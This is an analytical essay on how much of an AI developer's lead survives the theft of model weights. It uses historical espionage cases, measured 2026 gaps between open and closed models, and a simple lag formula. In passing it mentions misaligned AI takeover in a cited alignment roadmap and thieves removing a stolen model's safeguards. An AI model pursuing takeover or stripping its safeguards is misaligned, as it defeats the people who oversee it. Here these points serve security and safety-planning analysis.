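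Glitz and Meyersson's data come from the Stasi's electronic catalog, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall largely by luck. It records 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants sent between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the source and keywords for each. In their 2017 working paper, they used the keywords to match 151,627 of these items to 16 industrial sectors.

They then compared the flow of information with total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labor and capital. The productivity gap is the natural logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. In simplified form, their main equation is:

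change in gap over the next three years = *ρ* × (items received in the past three years ÷ output) + effects of patents, the initial gap, the sector and the year

A negative *ρ* means that sectors that received more stolen information caught up more, or fell behind less. The working paper's estimate is −0.049, with output measured in millions of euros. For a sector with a billion euros of output, an extra 1,400 items over three years would narrow the gap by 0.049 × 1.4, or about 0.069. The East German sector would then be about 7 percent more productive relative to its West German counterpart.

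The Stasi might have sent more spies into sectors that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson repeated the calculation using only the differences between sectors that came from where informants already worked in 1970. They also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the original one, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They also looked at the gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which didn't receive the Stasi's information, and found almost no sign that the same flow of information predicted changes in them.

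The published article concludes that East German productivity at the end of the Cold War would have been 13.3 percent lower relative to West Germany's without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. That is a large return for an intelligence service but small compared with the productivity gap between the two countries. East German industry was about 35 percent as productive as West German industry in 1989, according to the working paper's figures. If the published estimate is right, it would have been about 30 percent as productive without two decades of theft.

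The estimate is uncertain. The figure in the working paper was only about 6 percent, less than half the published one. The more detailed results below come from the working paper, so they may have changed too. It's also hard to compare productivity between a market economy and a planned one, because East German prices didn't reflect what customers would pay.

A country that steals technology continually can still fall further behind if the field moves fast enough. Electronics was the Stasi's main target, accounting for about two thirds of the matched items, but West German electronics companies went from being 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 to 5.2 times as productive in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage.

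By 1970 East German engineers had reverse engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 a factory in Dresden was producing 80 to 100 computers a year. In 1986 the company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered some of this material in 1988. According to the historian Kristie Macrakis, as relayed by OODA Loop, espionage stopped producing progress with such chips because they were much harder to make.

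The Stasi graded about 40 percent of its information and rated only 2.8 percent of the graded items "very valuable", but those items had by far the largest measured effect on productivity. Espionage also worked best in sectors where East Germany was already close to the West. An extra item narrowed the gap about six times as much in the quarter of cases with the smallest initial gaps as in the quarter with the second-largest gaps, and had no clear effect in the quarter with the largest. Engineers in the sectors with small gaps presumably understood what they received and had the equipment to use it. A leading AI company might likewise benefit much more from another developer's code or training notes than a newcomer would.

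Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. When a sector received more stolen information, it applied for fewer patents over the next three years. The 1,400 extra items in the earlier example would have cut applications by about 160, roughly half the average for a sector of that size. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, especially in a planned economy, but the result agrees with Macrakis's account of the archives. Macrakis considered the espionage program ultimately a failure, while Glitz and Meyersson call it a success because East Germany would have been even further behind without it. According to OODA Loop, Meyersson told a journalist that espionage is a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

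### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying weapons no longer saves much time or money, because they have become so complex that a copier needs almost the same industry, laboratories and experience as the original maker. Scholars of international relations used to assume that countries that were behind had an advantage, because they could copy what the leaders had paid to develop.

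In December 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship in October 1909, less than three years later. China has had far more trouble matching American stealth fighters, even with stolen information. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in the United States to helping hackers steal data on military aircraft, including fighters. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, more than eleven years after the American F-22, and the early ones flew with Russian engines.

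In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote a former American defense secretary, Ashton Carter, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Fighter engines are an example. A drawing shows the shape of a turbine blade, but much of the skill needed to make thousands of blades with almost no flaws isn't in the drawings. Gilli and Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine.

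Their article drew several replies. Robert Farley's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) accepted the argument for very advanced systems that depend on many industries, but doubted that it applies much to simpler weapons such as cruise missiles. This limit matters because a country can change the military balance with large numbers of simpler weapons. *International Security*, which published the original article, also published a critical exchange, *Military-Technological Imitation and Rising Powers* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019).

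Others thought China was in a better position than earlier copiers. Testimony published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, attributed the improvement in Chinese weapons to foreign technology and better manufacturing at home. CNAS (2019) warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did.

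Later events give this warning some support. In December 2024 people in China photographed two new tailless stealth aircraft in flight. By then the United States had secretly flown at least one demonstrator for its next fighter, and photographs can't show how good the Chinese engines and sensors are. But China was no longer just copying an American aircraft from the 1990s. It now looks like China started slowly and then progressed much faster as its own industry improved.

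### What carries over to a stolen model

Most of the delay in these cases came from manufacturing, which a stolen model doesn't require. The Soviet Union needed 900 factories and institutes to copy the B-29, and the result still wasn't quite identical. Copying a checkpoint produces exactly the same model, and an established AI company could probably run it within weeks.

The delay also has to be compared with how fast the victim improves its technology. The Tu-4 entered service about four years after Stalin's government ordered it, when the Americans already had a larger bomber. DeepSeek improved on R1 within months, but Microsoft was selling access to the original within days. AI improves much faster than aircraft did, but the delay in using stolen technology has shrunk even more. A thief who takes a new model can expect to use it while it is still among the best in the world, which the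 Soviet air force could not do with its copy of the B-29.

A much older theft more closely resembles the theft of a model. Glitz and Meyersson recount how two monks smuggled silkworm eggs from China to the Byzantine Empire in the sixth century. Silkworms, like files, are easy to reproduce once someone has them, and the theft broke China's monopoly on making silk. One theft was enough because the technology hardly changed. AI developers produce much better models every few months, so a stolen one starts to go out of date almost immediately.

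The older cases are a better guide to how the thief will do with its next model, since training one takes industrial capacity and skill. The Soviet Union built 847 Tu-4s, its copy of the B-29, while the United States built 3,970 B-29s. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States for most of the 1950s. It could copy a design, but it still had to build every bomber and bomb. A thief with a tenth of the victim's accelerators has a similar problem when running the stolen model and training a successor.

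Fuchs told Soviet scientists how to use plutonium but gave them none. Stealing weights is more like stealing the plutonium, because weights already contain the result of the victim's most expensive computing. A thief can keep building on that work, much as Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, but one that wants a larger model or a new architecture has to do its own pre-training. A shortage of chips would then hold it up, as a shortage of uranium held up Kurchatov.

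A model is easier to copy than an aircraft, but the thief learns less by copying it. Soviet engineers had to learn to make the Tu-4's parts, which probably helped them with later aircraft. Copying a file teaches the thief almost nothing about training. The thief may learn more by fine-tuning the model and continuing its reinforcement learning, but can do both without designing a pre-training run. If a company then stops training its own base models because it has a stolen one, its researchers could lose practice at making them, much as stolen technology seems to have displaced research in East Germany.

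Unlike a stolen bomber, a stolen model that is good at research might help design its successor. Tacit knowledge may therefore protect AI developers less than it protected weapons makers, though the historical cases can't show how much less.

The Soviet and East German records may also understate what thieves can achieve. Both countries had inefficient planned economies and would probably have struggled to keep up whatever they stole. Glitz and Meyersson quote a historian who argues that the United States became the world's industrial leader partly by illicitly taking inventions from Europe. American agents in Britain looked for skilled workers as well as machines. A well-funded AI company that hired some of the victim's researchers and had enough chips could likewise do much better with a stolen model than East Germany did with stolen electronics.

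## Calculate the lead that remains

The lead a developer keeps after a theft depends on how far ahead it was, how old the stolen checkpoint is, how soon the thief can use it, and how fast each side improves afterward. Nobody can know all of these exactly, but rough values are enough to tell a setback of a few weeks from the loss of most of a year's advantage. The lead before the theft is the easiest to look up, because several organizations measure how far behind the best followers are.

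### Measured gaps

Most of the measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI does this with its capabilities index, and its *Open-weight models* summarizes newer results on particular skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI (2026), the institute's American counterpart, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in five fields. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) describes a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka that uses a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index.

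| Date | Gap | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Open-weight models behind closed ones, general index | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 behind American models, five fields | CAISI |
| July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber tasks | AISI |
| September 2026 | About 7 months | Open-weight models behind closed ones, reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI |
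| October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber index | Epoch AI |
| Late 2026 | About 6.5 months | Chinese models behind American ones, dozens of tests | 80,000 Hours |
| December 2026 | About 3 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro behind closed models, Artificial Analysis index | HeadTopics |

These are all backward-looking gaps, and Epoch AI's four months is based on a lenient standard. For each day in the period, Epoch found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. It recalculated the uncertain scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of them. If the open model's score has to be higher outright, the gap is six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on average (90 percent confidence interval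 7 to 11). The leader in the earlier examples gains 15 points a year and would take about six and a half months to gain 8, so six months is probably nearer the truth than four.

The choice of tests matters even more. V4 was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on the tests CAISI had committed to in advance, some of which were private. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, and V4 scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, which had come out a day earlier. If GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving a task, V4's chance is about 7 percent. scaling01 found a similar spread for Kimi K3, which was about one and a half months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but more than five months behind on Epoch AI's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agents and short programming problems.

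The lead also depends on the day it is measured. According to HeadTopics, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out, because it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until the model's developer releases a better one.

It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. AISI's estimate of four to seven months was down from six to ten in 2025, while Epoch AI's general figure was up from three. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. For now, six to seven months is a reasonable central figure for Chinese models. Just Security puts the average since 2023 at about seven.

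### The lead before a particular theft

Published gaps compare released models, but the effect of a theft depends on the best model the victim has, including any it uses only internally. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason, citing some evidence that Chinese developers rush to release their best models. The two months are one writer's estimate. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says it is "quite possible" that Chinese developers also have very good private models. If they do, the true gap is smaller.

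On these figures, the leading American developer is about eight and a half months ahead of the best Chinese company. Its lead over another American developer may be only weeks. A company that has never trained a large model is much further behind, but it would also need longer to put a stolen one to use.

The published gap may already include the effects of theft. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes gains from espionage. If Chinese developers have been using stolen material for years, those thefts have already narrowed the gap, and subtracting their effect again would count it twice. The published gap is therefore a sensible starting point only for estimating the effect of a new theft.

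### A simple model

The following illustrative model leaves out a lot. Let *L* be the lead before the theft, *a* the stolen checkpoint's snapshot age and *d* the thief's absorption delay, all in months. The relative pace *r* is the thief's speed of progress from the stolen model divided by the victim's speed. Apart from the theft, both sides progress equally fast, so the thief's own models stay *L* months behind.

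On the day of the theft, the copy is *a* months behind. While the thief gets it working, the victim moves *d* months further ahead:

gap at first use = *a* + *d*, or *L* if that is smaller

After that, the victim gains one month of progress every month and the thief gains *r* months. If *t* is the number of months since the theft:

gap = *a* + *d* + (1 − *r*) × (*t* − *d*), up to a maximum of *L*

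The maximum applies because the thief can always go back to its own models.

Suppose the victim is six months ahead, the stolen checkpoint is one month old, and the thief needs a month to put it to use. The gap falls from six months to two. The table shows how the gap changes after that, in months.

| Months since the theft | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
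| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 2 | Thief ahead by 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 | Thief ahead by 2 |

A thief who only runs the copy (*r* = 0) loses the whole advantage five months after the theft. One who improves it at half the victim's speed keeps some advantage until month 9. At equal speed, the thief stays two months behind the victim indefinitely, and a thief who is 50 percent faster catches up in month 5.

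If *r* is below 1, the full gap returns after:

*d* + (*L* − *a* − *d*) ÷ (1 − *r*) months

This number rises steeply as *r* approaches 1. In the same example, recovering the gap takes 21 months at *r* = 0.8 and 41 months at *r* = 0.9. A small error in estimating a fast thief's pace therefore changes the answer by more than a year. When *r* is zero, the formula reduces to *L* − *a*, and the delay postpones the start of the thief's advantage without changing when it ends.

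The forward-looking lead, the time the thief still needs to reach the victim's present level, recovers sooner. With *r* = 0.5, the thief is two months behind when it first uses the stolen model, and at half the victim's pace it needs four months to cover that distance. By month 3 it would need six months, the same time its own models would take. With *r* = 0, the stolen copy never improves, so the forward-looking lead stays at six months even though the copy is better than the thief's own model for four months.

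A more realistic example, with an American victim and a Chinese thief, starts from a lead of eight and a half months. Claude Fable 5 was perhaps three and a half months behind Anthropic's best internal model at release. A thief who stole a similar model on its release day and had it working a month later would cut the gap to four and a half months. If the thief then progressed at half the victim's pace, the gap would return to its original size nine months after the theft. If the thief had instead stolen the newest internal checkpoint, the gap would have fallen to one month and returned to its original size sixteen months after the theft.

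### When the theft gains nothing

If *a* + *d* is more than *L*, the thief's own models are better than the stolen one by the time the thief gets it working. Suppose the lead is six months, the thief copies a checkpoint that is five months old, and it takes two months to get the copy working. The copy is then seven months behind the victim, while the thief's own best model is six months behind, so the theft doesn't change the gap.

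Such a theft could still be useful later if the thief could improve the copy faster than the victim improves its own models. At *r* = 1.5, the copy would overtake the thief's own models in month 4 and catch up with the victim in month 16. But a thief seems unlikely to progress so much faster from an old model than from a better one it already had, unless the old one was unusually good at research.

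Close competitors will often be in this position. If one American developer is a month behind another, stealing a checkpoint will raise the general capability of the developer that is behind only if the checkpoint is very new and the developer uses it very quickly.

### Continuing access

Each time a thief with continuing access puts a new checkpoint to use, the gap falls back to *a* + *d*, then grows until the next replacement. The table gives the lowest and highest gaps, in months, after the thief first uses a stolen model. It uses the same values as before, a lead of six months with *a* and *d* both at one month.

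| Relative pace | New checkpoint every 3 months | New checkpoint every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 6 |
| *r* = 0.5 | 2 to 3.5 | 2 to 5 |
| *r* = 1 | 2 | 2 |

The gap fully recovers in only one of these cases, when the thief can't improve the model and steals a new one every six months. Even then, it stays at its full six months for only two months before the next theft reduces it again.

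Continuing access also helps unskilled thieves much more than a single theft does. A thief who can't improve a model can still reach the victim's present level by waiting for the next checkpoint. With a theft every three months, that takes two to five months, compared with six months for a thief who gets only one copy.

People who call a developer's weights "presumed compromised" often mean something close to continuing access. Nobody has found a particular theft, and the presumption usually rests on a judgment that the developer's defenses wouldn't stop a capable state. Defenses that wouldn't have stopped a theft in March probably wouldn't have stopped one in June. Unlike a developer that has discovered a theft and can work out which file was taken and close the route, one that only presumes a theft has no date to count from and no known route to close, so an undiscovered intruder or insider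 may still be there. Linwei Ding, for example, copied Google's files for about a year. Just Security describes a similar problem with smuggled chips and distillation as "not a single breach, but a persistent pattern".

But even if the presumption holds, the thief may not get every checkpoint. Each theft means copying several terabytes, which gives the victim another chance to notice, and an intruder can lose access when a company rebuilds its systems. The thief may also be able to reach only the models that serve customers. With a lead of eight and a half months, an *a* of three and a half and a *d* of one, a thief who took a new product every three months and improved it at half the victim's pace would be between four and a half and six months behind. The victim would lose a significant part of its lead but keep more than half.

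The measured gaps are weak evidence against the worst case. If Chinese companies had been building their public models on recent American checkpoints, those models should be only a few months behind the best internal American ones, but they are an estimated eight or nine months behind. However, a government could keep a stolen model for its intelligence agencies, in which case public models would provide no evidence about it.

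### Uneven progress and uneven skills

The formula assumes steady progress, but some releases bring large jumps. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it cautions that its estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. A thief who copied the victim's previous model just before such a jump might have a checkpoint only a month old and still lack most of the new capability. It therefore helps to check what the victim achieved in that time before using *a* in the formula.

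The model also puts all of a system's skills on one scale. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that this can be misleading. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its choice. The best models achieved this in 20 tasks on average.

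The calculation should therefore use a separate *L* for each skill that matters. A thief gains most from a stolen model in the skills where the thief was furthest behind. For example, a developer in the position Moonshot was in with Kimi K3 might obtain a stolen checkpoint for which *a* + *d* is two months. The developer would gain nothing from the copy in everyday agent work, where Kimi K3 was only about one and a half months behind. If its gap in cyberattacks was six months, the copy would cut that gap to two.

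### How the victim and the thief might change speed

The victim may slow down after a theft, for instance because of new security rules. Suppose it is a fifth slower from the first day, while the thief improves the copy at half the victim's original pace. Nine months after the theft, the gap is 4.2 months, compared with 6 if the victim had not slowed down. The gap then shrinks because the thief's own models are now gaining on the victim too.

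That may be too pessimistic, since followers' speed depends partly on the leader. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. Besides distilling American models, Chinese developers adopt methods that Americans have already tested, and buy similar datasets and training environments months later at a lower price. If American companies kept new models internal for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from them, so the balance might change little. Holding models back would also increase *a* for a thief who can copy only deployed products, but not for one who can reach the training cluster.

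Drafting also means that the thief's speed depends on how far behind it is. A follower seven months behind has much more to copy than one two months behind. So although Chinese developers have kept pace since 2023, they might not keep pace when starting from a stolen model. A better assumption might be that the gap widens back toward its old size, quickly at first and then more slowly. If it regained half of the remaining loss every four months, the gap in the first example would be four months in month 5, five in month 9 and five and a half in month 13. A stolen model that is good at AI research would counteract this by making the thief faster just when it had less to copy.

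### Estimating the thief's pace from its chips

Computing power provides a partial check on *r*. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself put the US about 13 months ahead. That implies effective compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, grows about 13-fold a year, since 16^(12/13) is about 13. According to 80,000 Hours, distillation helps Chinese companies about as much as quadrupling their chips would. At the same growth rate, a fourfold increase takes six and a half months, which is the difference between the 13-month estimate and the measured gap.

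On this view, compute determines the gap between the two sides. A victim that gave up half its chips would lose a little over three months of its lead, but the lead would not shrink further.

Now suppose a thief with a sixteenth of the victim's compute steals the newest checkpoint and can use it at once. Suppose also, in the thief's favor, that its own training adds fully to the victim's. After six months, the victim's latest model has 3.6 times the effective compute of the stolen one. The thief has added a sixteenth of that, or about 0.22 times the stolen model's compute, for a total of 1.22. The victim is ahead by a factor of 2.9, which is about five months of progress. The thief has made only about one month of progress in six, so *r* is about 0.16. Over a full year, *r* averages about 0.23.

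Another approach ties speed directly to chips. If progress is proportional to the square root of compute, a thief with a sixteenth of the victim's chips has an *r* of √(1/16), or 0.25. A tenth gives 0.32 and a half gives 0.71. In the example with a six-month lead, the gap would recover after about 6, 7 and 15 months respectively. A thief whose chip count grew faster than the victim's would gain speed relative to the victim, but slowly. If it started with a tenth as many chips and increased them fivefold a year while the victim tripled its own, *r* would rise from 0.32 to only 0.41 after a year and reach 1 after four and a half years.

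The square-root rule can't be the whole explanation. Under it, a follower with a sixteenth of the chips would fall nine months further behind every year without any theft, but Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind since 2023. Learning from American companies probably explains most of the difference. For a Chinese company working from a stolen model, *r* is therefore perhaps between 0.2 and 0.8. The lower figure reflects its chips alone, and the upper one allows for continued distillation and help from the stolen model. After a single theft, a developer would then need between six and 21 months to rebuild a six-month lead.

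A large advantage in chips helps the victim less when the thief has continuing access. If *r* is 0.25 and the thief gets a new checkpoint every three months, the gap never exceeds 4.25 months, even though the victim has sixteen times as much computing power.

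## Decide which uses of the lead the theft destroys

A two-month lead may be long enough to keep a developer's customers but far too short for its planned safety research. So whether a theft has ended a lead depends on what the lead was for. People in this debate mostly want a lead for four reasons: to keep a dangerous capability out of others' hands, to have time for safety work, to earn money, and to hold a military or intelligence advantage.

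### Keeping a dangerous capability out of others' hands

For this purpose, the developer needs everyone else's models to remain too weak to do a particular kind of harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in common software. Once a thief has a working copy of a model that can do that harm, the developer permanently loses exclusive control of the capability, because the thief can remove the model's safeguards.

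Exclusive control can be useful even if it is brief. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May, Firefox's makers used the model to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Exclusive control would end even without a theft. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned in May that Chinese models could have advanced cyber capabilities within six months (Fox Business, *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*). If a thief had copied the model on the first day and needed a month to get it running, defenders would have had one month to prepare instead of six.

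What the thief does with the copy also matters, because a state that keeps the model to itself adds only one holder, while publishing it makes it available to everyone. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares this spread to that of nuclear weapons, which governments try hard to keep from rogue states even though their own arsenals would still be far larger.

A single theft gives the thief only what the model could do on that day, so the developer's later capabilities stay exclusive until someone else develops or steals them. A thief with continuing access gets each new capability soon after the developer does.

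### Having time for safety work

A developer that wants to stop and check its models needs a forward-looking lead in time. It can pause for as long as its rivals need to reach its present level.

Aschenbrenner called a healthy lead "the necessary buffer" for making AI safe. He thought a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin, but one to two months would leave none. He imagined, for example, spending an extra six months on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, partly for a similar reason. It argues that a close race pressures companies to release models faster and test them less, and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic would also gain commercially from the limits it recommends on Chinese competitors.

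Researchers disagree about how many months are enough. Daniel Kokotajlo said in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that solving alignment would obviously take more than three months and probably more than a year. If it takes more than a year, a six-month lead is too short even without a theft. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* summarizes Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's draft plan for a developer with a lead of one to 12 months. Once AI could take over AI research and safety work from humans, the developer would spend most of its lead on a pause and keep the rest in reserve. Greenblatt and Larsen call the draft very rough and say that even under this plan, the most likely outcome is arguably that misaligned AI takes over.

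After a single theft, the time available for safety work shrinks to the remaining gap and then recovers. In the earlier example, a six-month lead fell to two months and took until month 9 to recover. A developer that needed the time immediately would lose most of it, while one that needed it a year later might lose nothing. If the thief keeps access to the developer's systems, the available time stays short until that access ends. The pressure Anthropic describes also depends on what people believe about their rivals, so a false report of a theft could cause the same rush.

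Sacks has used the size of the lead to argue against safety rules. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him in June 2026 as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." He was objecting to the idea of an AI regulator modeled on the one that approves medicines. Aschenbrenner wanted to use the lead for safety work, while Sacks wanted to protect it from delays caused by safety rules. Sacks's claim is hard to test because he doesn't say what each month is for. A month could matter a great deal for fixing software before an attacker has the same model, but very little for keeping customers. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while he was in office, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that every month counts.

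### Earning revenue

A developer's income depends mostly on how many customers it can attract and serve, so the relevant lead is in the number of copies it can run. Capability matters to the extent that customers will pay more for the best model. A rival can come close in capability without coming close in sales. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, although Chinese models are only about half a year behind. Their revenue is low partly because most of them give their best models away.

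A single theft might therefore cost the victim little revenue, especially if the thief has few chips. Legal competition could easily do more harm. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model outranked Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking at roughly 40 percent lower cost, and that businesses were growing more interested in open-weight models. In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies win markets with cheaper models that are slightly behind the best. The same paper says, however, that businesses have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones.

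Continuing access threatens revenue more, because the thief could always offer something close to the victim's newest product. The victim would lose most to a thief that already had plenty of chips and customers, as Tencent did when it offered DeepSeek's model.

### Holding a military or intelligence advantage

For armed forces and intelligence agencies, the kind of lead that matters depends on the task. Finding flaws in an enemy's software takes a few copies of a very capable model. Reading a whole country's intercepted messages takes a huge number of copies, but the model may not need to be the best. A single theft can therefore end an advantage in finding flaws almost at once while leaving an advantage in reading messages mostly intact.

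Anthropic argues in its paper that a government can put a new AI capability into military use in "weeks, not years", and gives autonomous targeting, finding software flaws and coordinating swarms as examples. That is plausible for hacking, which needs only computers, but swarms also need aircraft, radios and crews who have practiced with them. A reader of an essay by Greenblatt asked who would win a fight if both sides had the same superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, but one side had ten times the computing power and a fifth of the drones. Knowing the size of a developer's lead in months isn't enough to answer that question.

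Aschenbrenner thought that even a few months' lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. If so, a theft that cut a lead from six months to one could matter more for military advantage than for any other use of the lead. Anthropic's scenario of a close race suggests that a lead in model capability may matter less than he thought. In that scenario, Chinese models are slightly weaker, but China adopts them faster and the balance of power shifts in its favor.

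Even without using the stolen model for operations, a thief can search privately for inputs that make it fail, and then use them against any army that relies on the model. After a single theft, these inputs should become less useful as the army switches to newer models, although a newer model may share some of the same faults. A thief with continuing access can study each replacement too.

### Greenblatt's argument about expected theft

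In early 2025 many people concluded from DeepSeek's success that China had nearly caught up. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap* that he had already expected a small gap, because China would probably steal whatever American companies built. He was writing about the case in which extremely powerful AI arrives soon. His argument has five premises:

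1. American companies won't have good enough security in time to keep a determined state out.
2. China will want the most important models enough to steal them, and will probably succeed.
3. China will also steal the algorithmic secrets behind them.
4. The two countries will then have roughly equal AI, however good China's own developers are.
5. The differences that remain will be in computing power, in how quickly each side adapts to what it has stolen, and in how well it uses AI. Computing power matters most, because AI can itself speed up the other two.

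The premise about security has reasonable support. The breaches of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 showed that small teams could get into important systems, although neither breach is known to have reached any weights. Greenblatt expected security to improve in stages. He thought a model that sped up AI research labor tenfold would be easy to steal, one better than top human experts would probably be stolen too, and security would hold by the time a model was far beyond human ability. Published figures suggest that even the first stage has not arrived, since Anthropic's staff estimated in March 2026 that AI had raised their output about fourfold.

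Several people with inside knowledge of the industry think China can already steal what it wants, but they haven't published proof. Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was 90 percent sure that both companies had Chinese spies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He warned that China could steal models at any time and cancel out any American lead. Kokotajlo also assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes the public accusations that American agencies made in September 2026, but those were about distillation. A spy inside a company may also be unable to copy several terabytes of weights.

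China is more likely to be able to get algorithmic secrets, because companies find them harder to protect. Toner told senators that cyber intrusions and insiders could expose American companies' secrets, datasets and hardware designs as well as their models. Greenblatt's argument depends heavily on China being able to get algorithmic secrets, because stolen weights alone soon go out of date.

The step from theft to equality is weaker. Staying equal requires a steady supply of new checkpoints and a short absorption delay. If China already has the access that Coxon and Kokotajlo suspect, its public models are still six or seven months behind. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy that relies on smuggled chips and stolen technology and still accepts a gap of one to two years. That is an outside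 commentator's account of China's plans, and the measured gap is already smaller. Neither the current lag nor this strategy refutes Greenblatt, because he expects China to try much harder once it sees how important AI is. But if security holds at his last stage, the equality is temporary, because the side with more computing power would probably build the strongest model first and the other side could no longer copy it.

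The premise about computing power is the best supported, and it limits what the argument shows. Greenblatt's "roughly equal" describes the level of the models and explicitly leaves out computing power, of which the United States has perhaps 16 times as much as China. He also wrote that even small improvements in security still seemed important.

### A three-month delay after a probable theft

Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and plans a three-month delay to test its newest model for safety. It then learns that the rival has probably stolen a checkpoint. One executive says the company can no longer delay, because the rival will overtake it. Another says the company has nothing left to lose by delaying, because its lead has already gone.

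Neither of them can know this yet. The developer first needs to establish whether the delay would stop training or only the release. If it postpones only the release, training can continue and the lead in capability hardly changes, though the company loses sales. If it also stops training, the lead shrinks every day. The table covers this second case, assuming that the theft happens on the day the delay starts and that the rival's own models improve at the developer's normal pace. Leads are in months of the developer's normal progress.

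| What the rival has | Lead after three months without the delay | Lead after three months with the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No stolen model | 6 | 3 |
| A checkpoint five months old, usable after two months | 6 | 3 |
| A checkpoint one month old, usable after one month, which it only runs | 4 | 1 |
| The same checkpoint, which it improves at half the developer's normal pace | 3 | 0 |
| The same checkpoint, which it improves at the developer's full normal pace | 2 | Rival ahead by 1 |

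The testing delay shortens the lead by three months in every row, and the theft determines whether the developer still has three months to lose. Before ruling out the delay, the developer needs to find out which checkpoint the rival took, how soon the rival can use it, and whether the rival has the chips and staff to improve it. If the rival improves the copy at half the developer's pace, it catches up as testing ends. The developer then needs another six months of training to rebuild a three-month lead.

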